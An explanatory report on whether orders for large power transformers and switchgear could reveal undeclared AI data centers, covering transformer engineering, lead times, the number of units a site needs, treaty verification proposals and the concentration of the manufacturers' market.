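# Large power transformer makers and the monitoring of AI data centers

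## How power reaches a large data center

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current. The largest ones, called large power transformers, connect power plants and heavy users of electricity to the high-voltage transmission grid. They weigh about 100 to 400 tons, and manufacturers build them to order. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022) estimates that more than 90 percent of the power consumed in the United States passes through one. A limited number of firms make the biggest units, including Hitachi Energy (Switzerland), Siemens Energy (Germany), GE Vernova (United States), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea) and TBEA (China).

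A large AI data center can draw as much power as a city. Its operator therefore takes power from the transmission grid through a substation, a site that holds transformers and the equipment that switches and protects them. If only a few factories can equip such a substation, their orders and deliveries might reveal an undeclared data center, one that its builder has not reported to the state or organization tracking the growth of AI.

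Most writing on the equipment focuses on shortages rather than monitoring. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), for instance, identifies the electrical equipment that AI data centers need and examines how weak points in its supply affect the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. These studies still provide much of the evidence on monitoring, because they record what the equipment is, how long buyers wait for it and who else is waiting.

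### From the transmission line to the rack

Inside a transformer, copper windings surround a core of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily. Alternating current in the first winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing field induces a voltage in the second winding. The ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of the turns in the two windings, so a transformer with ten times as many turns in the first winding as in the second converts 345 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts) to 34.5 kV. A generator step-up transformer raises a power plant's output to transmission voltage, and a step-down transformer lowers transmission voltage for a user.

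A transformer loses very little power, so the current rises as the voltage falls. In the three-phase systems that grids use, a transformer's capacity is √3 × voltage × current, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The useful power, measured in megawatts (MW), is slightly lower because voltage and current do not peak at quite the same moment. The ratio of megawatts to megavolt-amperes is called the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95, a 100 MVA transformer delivers 95 MW.

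The formula shows why high-voltage lines run all the way to a big site. A campus of 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) needs about 1,760 amperes per phase at 345 kV and about 17,600 at 34.5 kV. Heat losses in a given conductor grow with the square of the current, so they would be a hundred times higher at the lower voltage.

At the substation, the line first reaches high-voltage switchgear. The main device there is the circuit breaker, which cuts the current within a fraction of a second when a fault occurs. Switches beside it isolate equipment so that crews can work on it. A step-down transformer then lowers the power to medium voltage, roughly 1 to 35 kV, and medium-voltage switchgear divides it among the cables that run to the separate buildings. Entogo's *Power Equipment, Not Compute, Now Sets the AI Data Center Timeline* (2026), a press release from a Canadian equipment maker, gives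 the voltage of this campus-wide distribution as 33 to 35 kV at a 100 MW site.

Near each building, distribution transformers make the last big reduction in voltage. US law defines them as transformers with an input of 34.5 kV or less and an output of 600 volts or less, and the Department of Energy sets their upper limit at 5,000 kilovolt-amperes (5 MVA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*. Low-voltage equipment and backup batteries sit between these transformers and the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Entogo puts the power draw of a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about 120 kW, compared with 10 to 15 kW for a rack in ordinary corporate computing. At 120 kW per rack, the largest distribution transformer can supply about 39 racks, not counting power for cooling (our calculation).

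### Why factories build and test each unit singly

A buyer of a large power transformer begins by specifying what it needs. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), the buyer usually audits the factories that wish to compete, which can take several years, and sends the specification to those that qualify. Each of these factories then designs a transformer to meet it, works out the cost and submits a bid.

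Transformer requirements differ from site to site. Each unit must match the voltages of the local line and the user's own network, limit short-circuit current to what the surrounding equipment can survive, and fit the roads and railways on its route. An industry source told the U.S. Department of Energy that factories produce about 1.3 transformers per design. Pereira (2026) gives the same figure in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, written on behalf of the department's Office of Electricity, so twelve years of shortage and expansion do not seem to have brought standard models. An average of 1.3 implies that at least 70 percent of designs are built only once.

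Manufacturers test every large power transformer they finish, a practice that the trade fair CWIEME Berlin lists as a defining feature of this class of equipment. They often build only one or two units of a design, so they can't test samples from a batch as makers of small transformers can. A hidden flaw in the insulation could destroy a machine worth millions of dollars and cut off power to everyone it supplies. Limited test space also restricts output. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in 2022 that American factories test large power transformers and smaller types in the same space, and it identified this as a bottleneck.

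Custom manufacture helps an observer because the maker knows each transformer's voltages and capacity long before it ships, and the buyer cannot easily use it at a site with different voltages. But the specification describes an electrical connection and need not include what the buyer will do with the power.

### How long buyers wait

Lead time, the time from order to delivery, was around a year for high-voltage transformers in 2020 and 2021. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie recorded 78 weeks for power transformers in the first quarter of 2022 and 127 by the end of 2023. Its *Making the connection* (2025) gives US averages for the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers, down from 138 a quarter earlier, and 143.4 weeks for generator step-up units (144 in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*). Switchgear took 44 weeks. The survey groups transformers by type, not by voltage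 or capacity, so the 128-week average covers units of many sizes, and a buyer of a 300 MVA unit may well wait longer.

Lead times for generator step-up units eased in mid-2025 but then lengthened again. Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment as surging data center demand* (2026) cites Ben Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, for lead times above 160 weeks, or just over three years, by the first quarter of 2026. Lead times for high-voltage circuit breakers were 125 weeks in the second half of 2025, up from 77 in 2023. The breaker figures warrant some caution because Wood Mackenzie had earlier published an average of 151 weeks for the fourth quarter of 2023 alone.

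The 2026 evidence for substation transformers is weaker. Roseville Electric, a municipal utility in California, told Reuters that its wait for large units was passing three years and that it now buys equipment five years ahead for known projects. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Neither figure replaces the survey average, since the first comes from a single buyer and the second is the top of a range.

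Manufacturing takes up little of this time. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Energy estimated that production took more than six months, and it attributed total lead times beyond 20 months to factories having trouble getting parts or materials. Most of a 128-week wait must therefore be time spent in a queue. Entogo makes the same argument, though it sells equipment and the delivery times it advertises are for catalogue products. POWER magazine reports that some brokers go further, denying that there is a real shortage and blaming the delay on buyers' own procurement habits.

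Some buyers shorten the wait for a transformer by paying up front to reserve earlier production slots, and others order from abroad. About three quarters of the bids that Roseville receives now come from foreign sources, such as China and South Korea, and domestic suppliers typically quote longer waits and higher prices. A transformer ordered in mid-2025 at the average lead time would arrive in late 2027, so an observer with access to order books would in principle have more than two years' warning. The builders of the largest AI sites can afford to pay for earlier delivery, which would shorten that warning.

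### How many units a site needs

Definitions of a "large" power transformer vary. The U.S. Department of Energy used a threshold of 100 MVA in its 2014 study, and noted that the US International Trade Commission had used 60 MVA in a case about Korean imports. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, used two rules in 2011. A generator step-up transformer counted from 75 MVA if its high-voltage side was at 100 kV or more. A transmission transformer counted from 100 MVA, but only if its low-voltage side was also at 100 kV or more. The second rule excludes a transformer that steps 345 kV directly down to 34.5 kV for a data center, whatever its capacity. A register of large power transformers meant to include such units would therefore miss them if it used NERC's definition.

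The number of units follows from the load. Take as a working assumption that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 130 MW. That is 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. At a power factor of 0.95 the site needs 137 MVA. A 1 GW campus, with room for about 770,000 such chips, needs 1,053 MVA. Divide the requirement by the rating of one transformer, round up, and add one unit as spare capacity, so that the site can still run at full load with any one transformer out of service:

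units = ⌈ load in MW ÷ (0.95 × rating in MVA) ⌉ + 1

The results below are calculated from these assumptions. The third and fourth rows are for a builder who stays just under the 100 and 60 MVA thresholds.

| Rating of each unit | 130 MW site (137 MVA) | 1 GW campus (1,053 MVA) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MVA | 1 + 1 spare | 4 + 1 spare |
| 100 MVA | 2 + 1 spare | 11 + 1 spare |
| 96 MVA | 2 + 1 spare | 11 + 1 spare |
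| 59 MVA | 3 + 1 spare | 18 + 1 spare |

These ratings are round numbers, not the specification of an actual data center substation. The nearest published comparison is a list of typical American transformers, with 2011 prices, that the U.S. Department of Energy took from NERC. It includes a 300 MVA transmission transformer from 230 to 115 kV, which weighs 170 tons and cost about $2 million. A generator step-up unit between 13.8 and 345 kV is a closer match for a data center, since it also links medium voltage to transmission voltage, though in the opposite direction. At 300 MVA, it weighs 185 tons and cost about $2.5 million before transport and installation. A 300 MVA rating is therefore ordinary for such a unit, and five would have cost $12.5 million at those prices. Prices have since risen steeply; POWER magazine reports a 77 percent increase for power transformers since 2019. The total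 is still small compared with the cost of 770,000 chips, so a builder will not be kept from ordering a second spare, or ordering early, by the expense.

Smaller transformers also have advantages. At 34.5 kV, a 300 MVA transformer delivers about 5,000 amperes per phase and a 100 MVA unit about 1,700, and the medium-voltage switchgear behind each must be able to carry and interrupt that current. Smaller units also suit a campus that opens in stages, and losing one cuts power to less of the load. A builder might choose ratings near 100 MVA for these reasons, without intending to conceal anything.

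A gigawatt campus, among the largest single loads now being connected to a grid, adds perhaps five large power transformers to manufacturers' orders worldwide, or a dozen if they are smaller. (It would need at least 211 distribution transformers, even if each had the maximum rating of 5 MVA.) Eleven 96 MVA units can supply the same campus as eleven 100 MVA units, so a builder could avoid a reporting rule set at the usual threshold of 100 MVA without buying extra equipment. If the threshold were lowered to 60 MVA, the builder would need seven more units to avoid it, but the rule would also cover many more transformers that have nothing to do with computing. Even then, a single 59 MVA unit, just below the threshold, could supply about 43,000 H100s.

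### Visibility and leverage

A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that watching or controlling them covers nearly all of it. The concentration of transformer supply could serve an outside observer in two ways, which discussions of chokepoints often conflate. One is visibility, meaning what the observer can learn from suppliers about who is building what, and where. The other is leverage, meaning what suppliers or their governments can prevent by refusing to sell or service transformers.

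The power to refuse a transformer order and the ability of outsiders to learn about it can exist separately. A manufacturer may know a unit's site, voltages and delivery date but be barred from disclosing them. The U.S. Department of Energy found that most American utilities do not disclose who won a transformer contract, and bid terms normally require all parties to keep the result confidential. The manufacturer could still refuse the order, even though outsiders learn nothing about it. A government might also see every order in its customs records but have no power over a factory in another country.

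If factories with four fifths of world capacity report their orders, the observer sees a large part of the market and can concentrate on the rest. If the same factories instead refuse a customer, that customer needs only five transformers from the remaining fifth and may get them after some delay. Refusal therefore works only if nearly every factory takes part. Reporting has some value with much less participation, although a builder with something to hide will prefer factories that do not report. A sales record also stays useful for as long as someone keeps it, whereas a maker's leverage is greatest before delivery. After that, the maker can withhold only service and parts during the transformer's expected life of about 40 years.

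How much either is worth depends on the size of the sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They prefer tracking chips to relying on the detection of secret data centers, partly because of distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. They expect that a state evading a ban on large training runs would spread the work, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of what each of several sites might contribute. At 1.3 kW per chip, 5,000 H100s need less than 7 MVA. That is far below any definition of a large power transformer, and two distribution transformers of the largest size could carry it.

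## Three views on watching the suppliers

Researchers who plan how to monitor AI development disagree about how much an outside observer could learn from a data center's suppliers. Some argue that a large site needs too much electrical equipment to be kept secret. Others would use suppliers' records only to support stronger evidence, and a third group recommends tracking the AI chips themselves. Few discuss transformers at any length. Most of their arguments concern power supply or data center equipment in general, so applying them to transformer makers requires an extra inference.

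### Power equipment as a sign of large builds

The most direct claim about transformers comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on the security implications of AI. The report examines how the United States could run a secure national project to build AI far more capable than humans. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including executives of companies that design and build data centers. They expect delivery times for Chinese generators, transformers and other critical parts to lengthen "mysteriously", and would take this as a sign that China is diverting equipment to its own data centers.

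Harris and Harris start from the claim that Chinese industry makes most of these components. Within days of OpenAI's announcement of Stargate, its large US data center project, China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. The press usually reports this as $137 billion, but Harris and Harris put it at $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. They think it naive to expect Chinese factories to serve American AI companies ahead of competing Chinese projects. If the factories put Chinese projects first, American customers would wait longer, and any of them with an order in the queue could notice the delay without access to a factory's order book.

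The main difficulty, which Harris and Harris concede in a footnote, is that China would never announce such a policy, and American buyers would blame the delays on higher demand, rush orders or shipping problems. US waits for power transformers had already lengthened sharply before the investment they cite, so a longer wait alone can't show that diversion has begun. Even a correct reading would show only that China was building more, not where. The signal would also fade if the United States followed their advice to make as many transformers and other critical components as possible at home, because buyers who don't order from China wouldn't notice delays there.

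Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, connects the same prediction to repairs. If saboteurs disabled an American data center, China could withhold the parts its operator needed to restart it. This gives leverage to the government of the supplying country, but gives a foreign observer only a reason to worry.

Equipment already at a site is firmer evidence than a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs. According to the paper, a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, and even public satellite images show such lines at aluminum smelters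 and desalination plants with similar loads. A builder could bury the lines, but that would take a long time and satellites would see the digging. A builder could also convert a smelter that already has the lines, so the paper suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that it hasn't been turned into a data center.

This argument rests on physics, so a forged document or a front company does not defeat it. Its weakness is that it covers only large sites. The proposed treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different kinds of evidence would be for checking another country's compliance at several cluster sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity).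 The table gives some of their ratings, along with each cluster's load, calculated at 1.3 kW per chip.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical load | 130 MW | 13 MW | 1.3 MW | 130 kW | 21 kW |
| Time to reach the banned training scale | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Supply chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
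| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | not rated useful | not rated useful |
| Monitoring of electricity use | very useful | very useful | not rated useful | not rated useful | not rated useful |

Only the largest of these clusters would need a large power transformer. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 14 MVA, well under any threshold in use for a large transformer, yet it could complete a banned training run in little more than a day. A single 100 MVA transformer can supply about 73,000 H100s, more than 4,500 times the number that would bring a cluster under the treaty's monitoring rule. Evidence from transformer makers could therefore help enforce such a treaty at the largest sites, but it would contribute almost nothing at smaller ones.

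The supply chain records in the table also leave out transformer makers. Scher and colleagues would collect sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that sell servers, such as Dell and Lenovo. For power equipment they rely on satellites. A satellite can see a substation only once construction has begun, but by then a transformer maker may have held the order for two years. Scher and colleagues would interview hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling, among others, so inspectors could question transformer makers in the same way.

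### Supplier records as supporting evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge evidence by a stricter standard, asking what would work against a state determined to hide a violation that uses thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips from outside. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

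Baker and colleagues list "information from data center suppliers" among 15 supplementary mechanisms. This information would consist of suppliers' public statements and private disclosures, and it could help reveal hidden sites because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. Baker and colleagues call all 15 supplementary because each seems either very limited in scope or easy for a violator to evade, even when inspectors use it well. They don't say which fault applies to supplier information. Transformer records seem to have both, since they miss small sites and a builder can stay below a reporting threshold or buy from a factory that doesn't report.

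Baker and colleagues also argue that weak mechanisms are useful because evading one may expose the builder to a stronger one. In their example, a state hides a data center from satellites by building it underwater. Few companies have done such work, so the state would probably have to hire one of them, and an employee might then report the project or an intelligence service might learn of it. They acknowledge that the state could instead build underground or disguise the site as another kind of facility. These options would still tend to cost more and involve more people than building in the open.

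The same reasoning could apply to a builder who avoids the transformer makers that report their sales. Intelligence services can concentrate on the other factories if only two or three can make the unit, but if thirty can, the builder can place an ordinary order with one of them. The analogy with underwater construction is also imperfect, because a company that sinks a data center knows what it is building, while the staff of a transformer factory may believe they are equipping a steelworks. They can report a customer only if something about the order seems suspicious.

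Supplier staff may nevertheless become more important as witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and note that these lists probably omit others who could report a violation, including supplier staff. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people who develop AI, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers in the laboratories. The people who build and maintain data centers would be harder to replace. If so, building workers and suppliers' staff would make up a larger share of the people who know about a secret project, although a transformer maker's employees would still know less about it than the electricians on site.

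In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also favor combining imperfect methods. Three of their ten methods could draw on the trade in electrical equipment, and a state could use all three without the consent of the country it suspects. It could monitor energy use, search customs records for unusual movements of key components, and follow large payments. Their examples of components are mostly chips, but their account of customs data also covers other equipment and raw materials. They would treat a surge of imports into a region as evidence of a violation if it far exceeded what the region's declared data centers could need.

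For transformers, an analyst would first have to subtract demand from all other users. Wasil and colleagues also explain how a violator might defeat each method. A data center inside a power plant could escape energy monitoring, shell companies could hide payments, and domestic manufacture could keep components out of customs records. Most countries would find it very hard to make advanced chips themselves, but a Chinese builder can already order a large power transformer from TBEA without any import appearing in customs data.

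The value of combining records depends on whether they fail for different reasons. A shell company hides the builder's name from a bank, but an imported transformer still passes through customs. If the same shell company signs the factory's contract, however, it hides the builder's name in both the financial and the sales records. Forged documents raise a similar problem. In discussing financial audits, Baker and colleagues suggest that forgery is harder when employees can report it, and the same should be true of a transformer maker's books.

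Used this way, a supplier's record would show inspectors or satellite analysts where to look next, but it would rarely prove a violation. Its value then depends on how many leads it produces for each real data center, since an observer who must investigate hundreds of ordinary substations to find one hidden site may do better to put the effort elsewhere.

### Tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart would spend most of that effort on chips. In their example of distributed training, a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 MW, roughly the load of 5,500 American homes. They use an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity above 10 MW, so the state might not have to build anything new. Even if splitting the work made it 30 percent more expensive, they think a state bent on evasion could easily afford the difference.

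They add that an agreement on AI should track the thing it regulates. More than 80 percent of data center electricity went to non-AI work, according to a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that predates much of the current construction. Inspectors who started from data centers would visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks no state wants foreigners to see. Transformers are even less specific to AI, because power plants, grids and factories also buy them.

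Technical progress also makes power a poorer guide to computing capacity each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt every year. At that rate, a transformer that arrives 128 weeks after its order could support about three times as much computing as it could have on the day of the order. They also cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. If both trends continued for three years, a model that takes 100,000 H100s today would need little more than 1 MW, which a single distribution transformer can supply.

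One reply, in the same paper, is that greater efficiency helps everyone, so whoever has the most computing power may still build the most capable systems. An observer who wants to know who leads in AI can therefore concentrate on the largest sites, which still need large power transformers. But keeping a fixed, dangerous capability out of everyone's hands requires tracking ever smaller clusters, which will soon be too small to need large power transformers.

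The best argument for tracking chips is that their supply depends on a few companies, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. A verifier stationed at these firms could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data center.

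The same few firms also give governments leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that states could halt production of new AI chips as a last resort. Halting production of large power transformers would also stop new AI sites, but it would leave power companies unable to replace failed units. A government's threat to cut off chips is therefore somewhat credible, but a threat to cut off transformers would be credible only against particular customers or countries.

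A product can be scarce even when many firms make it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, as saying that the bottleneck for AI is his company's output, not the supply of power. Transformer buyers who wait two or three years would point to a different bottleneck. An observer can't tell from either shortage how many firms it would have to watch. Forty transformer factories can all have full order books, and a data center builder willing to wait or pay more can approach any of them.

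Koopmanschap and Barten also sort the policies in eight published proposals, including those of Baker, Wasil, Scher and their colleagues. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and five include monitoring of power consumption. None of the tables has an entry for the makers of power equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten identify no approach built on transformer makers. Some proposals may still mention these companies, because the tables group similar policies together and omit the supplier information that Baker and colleagues list.

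Chip tracking also has gaps, some of them large. Tracking new production does not find chips that have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI, a research organization, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Working from that count, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

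Transformer evidence could help with these missing chips if someone had gathered them in one place. A million H100s on a single campus would need about 1.3 GW, which would require six 300 MVA transformers, including a spare. If the chips were spread over 200 sites of 5,000 each, they would need no large power transformers. The evidence could therefore put an upper limit on the possible size of a hidden cluster, but could not show that none exists.

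Watching transformer makers could also help locate data centers. Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's search for large facilities had identified sites holding only 15 percent of the total. Chips can move or change hands after their first sale, while a large power transformer is heavy and custom-built and usually stays where the buyer installs it. Chip and transformer records therefore provide different information, and Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data center construction as well as chips. They even think focusing on data centers may be enough for regulation within one country, because companies are less able than states to hide their work.

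### Where the views can be tested

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Whether a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips matters depends on what an agreement bans and how dangerous such a cluster could be, which facts about transformers can't settle. For sites of 100 MW and more, however, the researchers make or imply several testable claims.

Harris and Harris believe that China controls most production of critical data center equipment. The argument that evasion exposes a builder works best if very few factories remain outside the reporting system. Both claims depend on who can make transformers of the size and voltage that a data center needs, and on how quickly new factories start making them. Those manufacturers may be a much smaller group than all transformer makers.

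Another question is whether an order identifies a data center. The buyer may be a utility or a developer whose name an observer wouldn't recognize, and the order may look the same as one for a new factory or a replacement for an aging grid transformer. If manufacturers don't know the final user, a law requiring them to report orders will mostly produce a list of substations. If they do know, orders can give an observer earlier warning than satellites can, because delivery takes so long.

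A builder might also avoid ordering new transformers by reusing an existing site. Scher and colleagues worry about converted smelters because the lines and substations are already there, and the same concern applies to power plants and other industrial sites. Evidence about how companies have powered large AI sites can show whether such reuse is rare or a practical way to build at scale.

The last claim is that governments could make manufacturers cooperate. Reporting would mean disclosing contracts they now keep confidential, and refusal would mean giving up sales that a competitor might take. Western suppliers' withdrawal from Russia is a test of refusal, because Russian buyers had a strong reason to find replacements and Chinese factories were still free to sell to them.

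## Who builds large power transformers and high-voltage switchgear

*Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization* (Christoffersen, 2025) identifies about 130 companies that can build transformers above 100 MVA. Christoffersen, of the consultancy Rystad Energy, compiled the list factory by factory as part of a survey of 196 manufacturers that make power transformers above 10 MVA at 324 plants in 51 countries. A few international groups account for much of the output, while smaller firms serve mainly their own regions.

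The survey also shows what an outsider can learn without a manufacturer's help. Christoffersen used shipping records, public tender results, government lists of licensed manufacturers and large buyers' lists of approved suppliers, and tracked the growth of factory buildings in satellite images. These sources show that a factory exists and roughly what it can build, but not who has ordered from it. Even the estimates of output are uncertain. The plants' combined nameplate capacity (what they could produce on paper) exceeds world demand, yet their order books are full. Christoffersen thinks that either the factories run below capacity or his model overestimates their capacity.

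Nearly 60 percent of this capacity is in Asia, and half of that is in China, or about 30 percent of the world total. Zheng (2026), in *Role as transformer producer enhanced*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts China's share of transformer capacity at 60 percent and attributes the figure to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The two estimates can't both be right for the same class of transformer. The higher one may include small units, or it may be Asia's share. Christoffersen states a minimum size and explains his method, so his estimate is the better guide to large units. His estimate doesn't support Harris and Harris's claim that Chinese industry makes most critical data center components, at least for large transformers. But an observer with no access to factories in China would still miss close to a third of world capacity.

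### The leading makers

The best public sales figures come from *Case M.9447* (2020), the European Commission's decision approving Hitachi's purchase of ABB's power grid business, now called Hitachi Energy. The Commission published market shares as ranges to protect business secrets. The table gives world shares for 2018 under the makers' present names and combines ABB's share with Hitachi's. A dash means the Commission did not list the firm among the leading suppliers of that product.

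| Maker | Head office | Power transformers | High-voltage switchgear | High-voltage circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy | Switzerland | 10–20% | 10–20% | 20–30% |
| Siemens Energy | Germany | 10–20% | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| GE Vernova | United States | 5–10% | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| TBEA | China | 5–10% | – | – |
| China XD | China | 0–5% | – | – |
| SGB-SMIT | Germany | 0–5% | – | – |
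| HD Hyundai Electric | South Korea | – | 0–5% | – |
| Hyosung | South Korea | – | 0–5% | – |
| Pinggao | China | – | 0–10% | 0–5% |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Japan | – | – | 5–10% |

Hitachi supplied these figures and had a reason to present its competitors as strong. The Commission also set no minimum size for a power transformer. Its category covers everything from small substation units to converter transformers for direct-current lines, as well as shunt reactors, which regulate voltage. The shares for units of 100 to 300 MVA, the sizes a large data center would use, could be quite different.

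The ranking has also changed since 2018. Neither HD Hyundai Electric nor Hyosung, both Korean, appears among that year's leading transformer suppliers, but by late 2024 the two had unfilled orders worth more than $10 billion, according to the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). Hitachi Energy had more than $30 billion. These totals probably include other equipment, so the comparison is rough, but both Korean firms would surely appear on a current list.

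Below the leaders are many national and regional makers, including Končar in Croatia, Tamini and Getra in Italy, Astor in Turkey and Virginia Transformer in the United States. Toshiba of Japan is also in this tier, based on the 2018 figures. Some of these firms already sell to data centers. The IEA reports that Virginia Transformer has won several contracts to supply them, with deliveries in 2026 and 2027. Monitoring only the biggest groups would miss those sales.

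Only about a quarter of Christoffersen's 130 companies build transformers above 1,000 MVA, which is larger than data centers need. Those companies can almost certainly make a 300 MVA transformer for a 345 kV line, but some of the others may stop at lower voltages. Somewhere between about 30 and 130 companies could therefore supply such a unit.

A new firm can't join this group quickly. The IEA points out that it needs large ovens to dry the insulation and a laboratory that can test at high power. S&P Global adds that skilled workers wind the copper coils by hand. But a firm that already makes 60 MVA transformers has most of these skills, and could start making larger ones much sooner than a newcomer could.

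### How mergers produced the list

Several of the Western names result from two decades of mergers and sales. Siemens bought the Austrian company VA Tech, a competitor, in 2005. The French company Alstom sold its transmission and distribution business to Areva and bought the transmission part back in 2010. General Electric acquired Alstom's power and grid businesses in 2015. Siemens and General Electric have since split off their energy businesses as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova. A former Alstom factory may have had four different names by now, so an observer's register should list factories as well as companies.

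Hitachi agreed in December 2018 to buy 80.1 percent of ABB's grid business, and the European Commission approved the purchase in May 2020. ABB was the leading maker of power transformers, but Hitachi had less than 5 percent of world sales and sold no stand-alone transformers in Europe. The purchase therefore gave the largest firm a new owner without making the market much more concentrated.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where it builds. Hitachi Energy's expansion program covers transformer plants in Germany, China, Vietnam, Australia, Brazil and the United States. Switzerland or Japan could require the company to report its orders, but Chinese law might prevent its Chinese plants from reporting theirs. To monitor all of the company's plants, an observer would have to deal with several governments.

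Some makers have also colluded in secret. In October 2009 the European Commission fined seven power transformer producers a total of €67.64 million for dividing up markets, according to RTTNews' *European Commission imposes EUR 67.64 mln fine on seven power transformer producers*. ABB (2009) confirmed that its fine was €33.75 million, about half the total. The Commission had raised ABB's fine by 50 percent because the company had taken part in a similar arrangement before.

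The firms called their arrangement a "Gentlemen's Agreement" and worked hard to hide it. The Commission began its investigation in February 2007 with surprise inspections, which an outside researcher or a foreign government would not have the power to carry out. It reached a decision two years and eight months later, slightly longer than the average wait for a power transformer in 2025. Investigators working at that pace could establish what a factory had sold, but perhaps only after the transformer was running.

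### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one firm has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten firms at 10 percent each has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10 percent each add a total of 400.

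The Commission's ranges put the HHI for power transformers between 250 and 1,200. The upper limit assumes that Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy have 20 percent each, TBEA and GE Vernova have 10 percent each, and no other firm exceeds 5 percent. The squares of the four leaders' shares then add up to 1,000, and the remaining 40 percent of the market adds at most 200, if eight firms have 5 percent each. The lower limit assumes that the four leaders are at the bottom of their ranges and tiny firms make up the rest of the market. Shares in the middle of the ranges give an HHI between about 600 and 700.

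Published market shares conflict partly because they cover different products and areas. The table below applies the same calculation to four market definitions. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Market in 2018 | Four largest firms together | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All transformers, world | 15–40% | 125–850 |
| Power transformers, world | 30–60% | 250–1,200 |
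| Power transformers, EEA | 55–90% | 925–2,350 |
| High-voltage switchgear, world | 20–50% | 150–950 |

The industry looks more fragmented when distribution transformers are included, because many more firms can build small units. It looks more concentrated when only Europe is counted. ABB and Siemens each had 20 to 30 percent of European power transformer sales, and SGB-SMIT had 10 to 20 percent. Whether the industry can fairly be called concentrated therefore depends on whether one uses European or world figures.

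In the Hitachi decision, the Commission repeated that it is unlikely to object to a merger between firms at different stages of a supply chain if the merged firm has less than 30 percent of each market and the HHI is below 2,000. The world market for power transformers is well under both limits, but the European market could exceed the second. For mergers between direct competitors, the Commission also considers how much the merger raises the HHI. It treated increases below 150 as harmless even where the HHI was already above 2,000.

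Authorities use these thresholds to judge whether a merger will harm customers, which is a different problem from monitoring. Customers are fairly safe with five good suppliers, and an observer can cover that many without much trouble. But a market with one large firm and eighty small ones may have a moderate HHI and still be very hard to monitor. The index mostly reflects the largest firms, and a builder trying to avoid detection would be interested in the small ones, which barely affect it.

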